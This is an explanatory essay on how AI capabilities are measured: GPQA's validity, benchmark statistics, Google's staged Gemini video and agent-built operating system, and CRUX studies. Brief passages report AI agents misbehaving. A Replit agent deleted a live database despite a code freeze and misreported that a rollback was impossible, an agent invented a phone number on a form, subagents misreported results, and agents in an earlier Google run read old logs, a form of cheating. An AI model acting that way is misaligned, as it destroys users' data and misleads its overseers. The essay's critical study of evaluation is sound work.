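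Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish three claims that a good GPQA score might support. The narrowest is that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. The second is that it accurately answers graduate-level questions in those sciences in general, not only multiple-choice ones. The broadest is that it has a general ability to reason, which carries over to problems beyond any human specialism. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the underlying point in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

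The framework that Salaudeen and colleagues propose borrows five kinds of validity from psychological testing.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A question for GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the whole subject? | Do the questions represent all of biology, physics and chemistry, or mostly the writers' own specialities? |
| Criterion | Does the score match or predict an established measure? | Do models with higher scores also do better in doctoral qualifying exams? |
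| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality and nothing else? | Does a high score come from scientific reasoning or from remembered facts? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would the model still be right if nobody offered it four answers? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Might a laboratory replace a chemist with a model that is only good at exams? |

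For the narrowest claim, content and external validity matter most, because the test directly measures what is claimed. GPQA does reasonably well on both, since specialists wrote the questions and the format is common in universities. A claim about some other measurable skill needs criterion validity. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that its scores predict performance on other specialised assessments. To infer from GPQA that a model can diagnose patients, someone would have to show that the test captures scientific reasoning and that medical reasoning draws on the same ability.

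*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) directly compares multiple-choice tests with written answers. The researchers trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would get 25, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing would get 10. GPQA was built with precautions against such shortcuts. But on SuperGPQA, a larger test that other researchers built with help from language models, the model scored 34 per cent, where guessing would get 10.

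Chandak and colleagues then removed the options, had models write their own answers, and used a second model to check each one against the official answer. On hard competition mathematics, multiple-choice marks scored only 0.26 for agreement with the true marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The new method scored 0.97. Multiple-choice marks also agreed poorly with the marks people gave to written answers on GPQA Diamond. With the new method, several models changed places in the rankings, and tests that had looked almost solved showed more room for improvement. A multiple-choice score of 95 per cent therefore probably overstates how often a model would answer these questions correctly without the options.

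However, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a trick. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, found that models can often infer the question from the options, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

The broadest claim depends on construct validity, which has three parts. A test of reasoning should cover the different skills that make up reasoning (structural validity). Its scores should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity), and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as memory (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues found all three unproven for GPQA. Memory is a particular concern because the questions may have been in a model's training data, as old programming problems were in GPT-4's.

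Vals AI tested several models with extended reasoning on and off, and the scores offer some evidence that the models don't rely on recall alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67.4 to 75.3 per cent with reasoning on, and Grok 4 Fast rose from 62.1 to 85.4. If each model had much the same facts available in both settings, recall alone cannot explain the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with reasoning on, but it wrote about the same amount either way, whereas Claude wrote nearly eight times as much with reasoning on. Writing out intermediate steps therefore seems to help on GPQA, so the test does reward reasoning in that technical sense. This doesn't show that a model can choose a research problem or notice that an experiment has gone wrong, which graduate students also have to do.

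GPQA scores can also reflect skills unrelated to science. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model capable of answering the questions can score worse than random guessing if it doesn't follow the instructions. A GPQA score is weak evidence that a model reasons at the level of a graduate student, though current models may well do so.

### What a two-point lead is worth

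Even for the narrowest claim, 198 questions is a small number. A different set of similar questions would give a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 85 per cent on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The model's score on a very large set of similar questions would probably lie between 80 and 90 per cent. Epoch AI's standard errors for the models it tested are about the same size, ranging from 2.0 to 3.2 points.

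Suppose a rival scores 87 per cent, a lead of two points, or four questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.5² + 2.4²), or about 3.5 points. Two equally good models would then differ by at least two points more than half the time.

Both models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If the leader alone is right on eight questions and its rival alone on four, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.5 points to about 1.7. Pairing helps because the models mostly get the same questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 48 questions and pairing would barely reduce the error. The method needs each model's result on every question, so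 nobody can apply it to a table of total scores.

Even in a paired comparison, a four-question lead after one run isn't convincing. The strongest evidence it could provide is if the two models disagreed on only four questions and the leader got all four right. Two equally good models would produce a sweep like that one time in eight, the same chance as four coin tosses all landing the same way up. Scientists conventionally require a probability below one in twenty, which takes a sweep of at least six questions, or a three-point lead. Repeating the test reduces the luck in individual answers, but not the luck in which questions the test contains. On Vals AI's table, 2.3 points separate first place from tenth, so the order of the leaders means very little. The rise from 31 to 95 per cent, however, is far too large to be chance.

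### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark papers report this kind of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that might contain language model benchmarks. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 specialists read them and kept 445. The specialists then answered standard questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

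They found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Although 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent chose their tasks entirely from easily available data, and another 27 per cent did so in part. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

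Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including anything it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, for instance by checking whether a strict answer format costs models points.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability. An exam designed for pupils without calculators uses easy numbers, so it is a poor guide to how models handle large ones.
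4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions back.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make, to see whether they come from a lack of the ability in question.
8. Explain, with evidence, why the benchmark is a valid measure of something that matters in practice.

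They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of that subject. They are less satisfied with its use as evidence of logical reasoning, the same leap companies make with GPQA.

The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it is better evidence about academic habits than about marketing. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper never justifies it.

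### Estimating abilities from many scores

To check convergent and discriminant validity, researchers need the scores of many models on many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, attempts this with a statistical model. The starting point is a method that psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from test results:

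x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a language model's test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each test, such as from a confusing instruction. If two tests depend on the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together.

When the method is applied to language models instead of people, an "ability" it finds may be little more than size, because bigger models tend to do better at almost everything. Computer scientists' methods for predicting scores from size leave out the error term. Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where abilities depend partly on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a language model, and each test has its own error term. Scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at 100 per cent.

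Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. GPQA was not among them. The ordinary psychological method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tests shared. The combined model produced three substantial factors, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. But in the same thesis, a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to explain most of the change from one factor to three. Adding size did improve the model on two standard measures that weigh accuracy against complexity.

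Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task the model had not seen. The combined model beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average error, 1.16 against 1.47. But the improvement was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 64 per cent of the time. That calculation treated the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing them task by task, as with the GPQA questions, lowers the figure to about 18 per cent, which is still too high to rule out chance. One task, working out when someone was free, accounts for about 70 per cent of the total gain.

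This kind of analysis can show which test scores rise and fall together, and whether a set of scores contains information beyond the size of the models. It can't show that a factor is "reasoning", because a researcher has to look at the tasks in each group and decide what they have in common. Kearns acknowledges this, and adds that the data cannot establish what causes a score. Many models on the leaderboard are also closely related. An earlier study had reduced 3,862 of them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, so 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The method also requires each model's size, which the leading companies rarely publish.

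### When an imperfect test is good enough

Some flaws in a benchmark can leave the ranking of models largely unchanged, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. *BenchMarker* provides some evidence for this. Removing questions that had appeared online or that models could answer by shortcuts did not significantly change the ranking, but removing badly written questions did. Chandak and colleagues also saw rankings change when models had to write their own answers.

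A test can also be useful even if people disagree about what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a test of olympiad mathematics problems that reliably predicts how well models answer university algebra questions. It would be valid for that purpose whether or not it measured "mathematical reasoning". They add that methods that improved results across several benchmarks have also tended to help on new, practical tasks. That evidence concerns training methods more than individual models, and they cite other research in which benchmark scores failed to predict practical value.

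To defend GPQA in this way, researchers could record the scores of many models and then give the same models work that scientists need done, such as finding the fault in an experimental plan. Specialists would mark the results without knowing which model had produced them. Higher GPQA scores should go with better work, including among models released after the researchers made their predictions. GPQA scores should also predict the quality of scientific work better than model size or history test scores do. Otherwise GPQA would only be measuring general ability, which any hard exam might do.

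The study would need models with a wide range of scores, because those now at the top are too close together for GPQA to predict much about them. It would also need a good measure of scientific work. Artificial Analysis lists two newer tests that come closer to measuring this than GPQA does. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research workflows that specialists wrote and reviewed, and CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. Both are still benchmarks, so someone would have to check them against the work of an actual laboratory.

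## Two Google demonstrations: the Gemini video and the $916 operating system

AI companies also support their claims by demonstrating their models. A demonstration can reveal abilities that no multiple-choice test covers, but the company chooses the task, prepares the model and decides which recording the public sees. Two demonstrations by Google drew admiration and complaints. A video from December 2023 misrepresented how people could use its Gemini model. In May 2026, the company announced that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The claim may well be true, but Google published too little for outsiders to check it.

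### The Gemini video

Google announced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023. Sundar Pichai shared a video called *Hands-on with Gemini* and wrote that the best way to understand the model's "underlying amazing capabilities" was to see them in action. In the video, a person chats aloud with Gemini while drawing, handling objects and shuffling cups. As the person turns a squiggly line into a duck, Gemini comments on each stage and offers facts about ducks. Robison (2023) wrote in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that the video seemed to show a model handling live video and audio.

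The conversation shown in the Gemini video never took place. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had prompted Gemini with still frames from the footage and typed text. Google dubbed in the spoken side of the conversation later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023).

*How it’s Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post that Google published on the day of the launch, shows the prompts Gemini received. When Chen gave it a photograph of a fist, it interpreted the image as someone knocking on a door. It named the game of rock, paper, scissors when he gave it all three hand photographs together and the words "Hint: it's a game." For the cup trick, Chen numbered the three positions and wrote down where the ball was in a fixed form, such as "empty, empty, ball". He showed Gemini two swaps with the correct answers filled in, and it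 then worked out a third. He acknowledged that it didn't always get this right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

Gemini could therefore interpret a short series of pictures, given written instructions and sometimes a hint. A model that watches live video also has to work out which moments matter, and here a person had picked them out in advance. The use of written instead of spoken instructions is easier to defend, because software for turning speech into text was already common.

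Google disclosed the method, but not where most viewers would see it. In the note under the YouTube video, Google said only that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's replies. The still images and typed prompts appeared in Chen's post on a blog for programmers.

Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, defended the video by writing that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". On 11 December Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's chatbot Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses. Hsiao may have been right about the wording of the replies, but the video was impressive because Gemini seemed to be watching and listening. Vinyals's description is more accurate, though it does not fit Pichai's invitation to see the model's capabilities in action.

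At the time, TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* reported that Gemini could not yet hold real-time voice conversations. About a year later, in December 2024, OpenAI began giving paying ChatGPT users a voice mode that could also see through a phone's camera, which was roughly what the video had shown. In 2025 Google presented a camera feature that talks a user through repairing a bike, which Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill* described. By 2026 Google was offering video input and real-time conversation to programmers who build on Gemini, according to a guide from AI Engineer (2026). The video misrepresented what Gemini could do in 2023, but it was a good forecast of what people would soon be able to use, so it was also wrong to take the staging as proof that the ability was far off.

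### The best of ten attempts

Even an unedited recording can mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose a system succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so a team that records ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one good recording. Researchers call this pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, then:

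pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A user who needs the system to work every time cares more about the chance that all k attempts succeed, known as pass^k.

A system that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one good recording in ten attempts, and a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost certain to produce one. A viewer who sees only the chosen recording has almost no way to tell the two systems apart. If each company had announced a single attempt in advance and shown the result whatever happened, the better system would have been four and a half times as likely to succeed.

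Editing helps the weaker system even more. If each of five tricks has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance of filming all five in one unbroken take is about one in 3,000. If the team can film each trick up to ten times and join the successful clips, the chance of showing all five rises to 57 per cent.

These calculations assume the attempts are independent. Repetition helps less if a system fails for the same reason every time, and more if the team improves its prompts between attempts. Google did not disclose how many attempts the Gemini video took. Chen wrote of one picture puzzle that "We have gotten Gemini to solve it", which could describe a success after one attempt or after many.

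A best-of-ten result is still useful when success is easy to recognise. If a test can show that code works, a programmer can run a model ten times and keep the version that passes, at ten times the cost. Someone having a live conversation cannot do that. One genuine success also proves that a task is possible, which is often what a government or security team needs to know early.

### An operating system for $916.92

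At its I/O conference on 19 May 2026, Google introduced the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and a new version of Antigravity, its software for running agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent needs a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act, remember its progress and recover from errors.

To show what the two products could do together, Google (2026) had a team of agents build an operating system, the basic software that manages a computer's memory, files and running programs. The system had to run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1993 shooting game Doom. Google reported that the agents succeeded "from a single prompt", using 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model and over 2.6 billion tokens. This would cost $916.92 at the prices Google charges programmers. An earlier and larger model,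 Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed at the task.

In the conference keynote, which FindTube's *Google’s New AI Built an Entire Operating System from Scratch* transcribes, the presenter said the agents had worked for 12 hours. He then tried to start Doom, but it didn't run because the system lacked some of the video and keyboard drivers it needed. He pasted in a prompt he had prepared, an agent wrote over a hundred lines of code, and the game started. Google's written account lists video and keyboard drivers among the things the agents were asked to build. The presenter may have used a copy without them to make a better show, but in the demonstration Doom ran only after a second prompt.

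Google divided the work among seven kinds of agent. A "Sentinel" turned the request into a plan and started an "Orchestrator", which split the project into stages and gave them to other agents. "Explorers" proposed strategies, "Workers" wrote the code, "Reviewers" checked it and "Critics" tried to break it. An "Auditor" looked for cheating, such as code that printed a test's expected answer.

The scaffold also dealt with two common problems in long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after starting a certain number of subagents, the Orchestrator saved its notes to files and handed over to a fresh copy of itself. A timer checked whether each agent was still making progress, and the Sentinel replaced any that was stuck.

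Google disclosed several weaknesses. The code fell short of what experienced programmers would write, and the operating system could not handle decimal arithmetic or isolate programs from one another for security. Google also said that an earlier run had finished suspiciously fast because the agents were reading the records of previous runs, which staff had forgotten to delete. The company then added safeguards against cheating and started again.

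### The critique from Princeton

Within days, Rabanser, Kapoor and three other researchers replied with *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. The five researchers, most of them at Princeton, call the "single prompt" description misleading because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, as Google discloses halfway through its post.

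Google's wording is ambiguous. The remark about length comes in a passage on how the company organised its agents, so it may refer to the standing instructions for the seven roles, with a short request added separately. In that case "single prompt" would be literally true, but the result would still have depended on thousands of lines of instructions. The critics ask whether Google had tailored the scaffold to this one task. Some evidence suggests it had not. Google reported that teams of agents also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a playable version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games. It also gave subscribers to its $200-a-month plan access to the same scaffold. But it gave no success rate for any of these projects.

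Google also wrote that the final run had no human guidance or corrections. Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defined this standard. Readers cannot tell whether an employee approved a step, restarted a machine or answered an agent's question, or how many attempts preceded the successful one. The number of attempts matters for both cost and reliability. If one run in five succeeds, a working system costs about $4,600 on average, excluding staff time spent on the scaffold.

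The agents might also have copied existing code. Small operating systems are a common project in computer science degrees, and many are available online. Google raised this possibility itself, but responded by describing the AlphaZero project instead of comparing the agents' code with public code. That was a weak answer, since programmers have published many versions of AlphaZero too. Even without copying, such a task may be easy for a model because its training text contained many similar programs, much as GPT-4 did well on old programming puzzles. A working system would then be poor evidence that agents can build new kinds of software.

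Google did not release the prompt, the finished code or the logs of what the agents did at each step. With them, an outsider could have investigated most of these points.

The critics credit Google for reporting the cost and the number of tokens, which many similar demonstrations leave out. They also accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. One reader objected that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the essay had just explained why nobody could check the account. That objection is fair for the Google run alone, but the critics' conclusion is still reasonable because they also base it on other long runs, including one they conducted themselves.

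The claim that agents built a basic operating system is plausible. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) made the broader claim that "Multi-day engineering efforts are collapsing into hours, if not minutes." A handful of projects, presented without success rates, code or a comparison with programmers, is not enough to support that.

### Rules for reporting a single long run

Rabanser and colleagues did not conclude that companies should stop running such experiments. A month earlier, Kapoor, Narayanan and others had launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run them more carefully. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy, realistic tasks and study its work closely.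 People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough for a company to train on, which can inflate scores. Scores can be too low when an agent fails because of a login page, or because nobody can afford a generous budget for hundreds of tasks. For example, Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000. Repeating it a hundred times would cost about $2 million.

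Open-world evaluations also have weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs are not enough to rank models, because the same model may do better or worse on another run. A single success is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, so they recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate for a given budget where possible. Experts have to spend time judging the work, and human help can make an agent look more independent than it was.

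They propose six rules for reporting. The table applies them to Google's operating system and to the first CRUX test, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app.

| Rule | Google's operating system | The CRUX app |
|---|---|---|
| State what the test measures | A working system that runs FreeDoom, but with broad claims about software engineering | Whether an agent can get a simple app into Apple's App Store |
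| Record human help | None in the final run, by an undefined standard | Five interventions, with the reason for each |
| Study and release the logs | No logs released | Logs studied and released |
| Monitor the run as it happens | Automatic checks for stuck agents and for cheating | Daily checks by people |
| Do practice runs first | Mentions earlier runs, without a total | Two practice runs, which stopped before submission |
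| Report the cost | $916.92 for the final run | About $1,000, plus $50 and eight hours of work for setting up |

Google arguably did better than CRUX on monitoring. The lack of logs is more serious, because without them nobody can check the rest of the account.

For the CRUX test, Kapoor and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. They were more interested in the submission process than in the code. The agent had to write and host a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a decision. It wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

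Four of the five human interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of login details it already had. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the scaffold for the crash was a judgement call, and because they published that judgement, readers can disagree with it.

The outcome was successful, but the researchers found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, instead of asking for help. They had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Building and submitting the app cost only $25. The other $975 or so went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

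The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality. The test also produced only one success, with no estimate of how often the agent could repeat it. But it supports the researchers' claim that an agent could take a simple app almost all the way through the process. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing, in case people began using agents to flood the store with apps.

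### Two research questions

Publishing an app follows known steps, but research often requires deciding what to do next. AI companies increasingly suggest that agents will soon do AI research. In many tests of this, an agent tries to improve a fixed score, such as the speed at which a small model trains. Other tests involve submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The selection problem returns here, because a company can generate many papers with little effort and report only those that reviewers accept. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

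Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a third method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a CRUX study from August 2026. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two submissions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

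They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful ones existed.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed earlier research, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

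The agents gave up those ideas after their first tests, which were small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it was looking for did not exist.

Both agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for criticism, and it never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. They also ignored instructions about length, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

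The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. The fault might have put the agents at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which the earlier agent had largely done without, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

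Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The study had no human comparison, and a researcher with only six days might have failed too, since the original authors spent months on their papers. But lack of time does not explain why the agents stopped exploring so early. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace, which they disclose. They released their reviews, along with the logs for only one of the two projects because the other paper was still unpublished. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the results show what agents could do in the summer of 2026.

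In an essay about the study, AI as Normal Technology considers what would happen if agents were good at engineering but poor at open-ended research. If engineering took half the time on a project and agents made it a hundred times faster, the project would still take 50.5 per cent as long as before, so it would go less than twice as fast. This calculation, known as Amdahl's law, depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research, which the researchers acknowledge they do not know. Companies have already used agents to make AI systems faster and cheaper to run, work in which a computer can measure each improvement.

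## How often AI agents can repeat a success

One successful run, such as the one behind Google's operating system or the CRUX app, doesn't show how often the agent could succeed again. Two failures of products in public use show why the success rate matters.

In July 2025, a Replit programming agent that technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates other text, so this one is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion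 unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. The separation doesn't make the agent obey more often, but it prevents deletions by keeping live data out of the agent's reach.

New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, only answered questions, so it was not an agent, but the city expected people to act on its answers. Landlords in New York must accept tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. When The Markup (2024) asked the chatbot about this, it got the correct answer once, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. A lawyer asked whether tenants can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot firmly said no. The Markup entered his question twice more, word for word, and got drastically different answers.

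Mayor Eric Adams admitted that New York City's AI chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

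The bot therefore had two faults. It repeated the same error to ten people, and it sometimes changed its answer to an identical question. A test that asks each question only once cannot distinguish between these faults.

### Two agents with the same score

Most agent benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single run. Two agents could both average 90 per cent on a test of ten tasks in different ways. One could always solve the same nine tasks and fail the tenth, while the other could solve every task nine times out of ten, with nobody able to tell in advance which attempt will fail.

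The difference shows when the agents have to repeat their work. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds on all k attempts with probability p^k. A benchmark's pass^k score is the average of this over all T tasks:

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

If a task counts as passed only when all eight attempts succeed, the agent with one fixed weakness scores 90 per cent, while the agent with unpredictable failures scores 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

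| Agent | Accuracy | All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves nine tasks, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves each task 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |

An airline could make good use of the agent that always fails the tenth task once its staff had identified that task and given it to a person. They would have to check everything the unpredictable agent did, but that agent would look better in a demonstration edited from the best of eight recordings.

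### Four dimensions and twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. The American aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, so engineers have to count rare disasters separately from common glitches. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

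| Dimension | What it asks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
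| Safety | How much harm does it do when it goes wrong? | How often it breaks rules; how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline's customers. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made tools fail.

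**Consistency.** The measure of consistent outcomes is the average, over all tasks, of:

(2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The imaginary agent with one fixed weakness would score 1, and the one with unpredictable failures would score 0.64 over enough runs.

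This formula comes from the version that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published. The formula in the February preprint could give a task only two values, one for unanimous runs and one for any disagreement, so a four-to-one split scored the same as three to two. In the ICML version, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

Even the corrected measure is rough with so few runs. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because on some tasks all or nearly all the runs would have the same result by luck.

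Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the computing resources they used for identical tasks varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. A simpler explanation is possible, because the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to an agent that fails every time. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, even though users would welcome the improvement. The score returns to 1 only as the agent approaches solving the task every time.

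**Robustness.** To measure sensitivity to wording, the researchers divided an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. An agent that solved 80 per cent of the original tasks and 68 per cent of the reworded ones would score 0.85. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but they varied considerably in how well they handled rewording. An agent might therefore recover from a failed connection but go wrong when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". GPT-4o generated the rewordings, so some failures may reflect small changes in meaning.

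**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was of having succeeded. They scored the answers with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that solves 90 per cent of its tasks and always reports 90 per cent confidence scores 0.91. It would score 1 if it reported 100 per cent confidence on every task it solved and 0 per cent on every task it failed.

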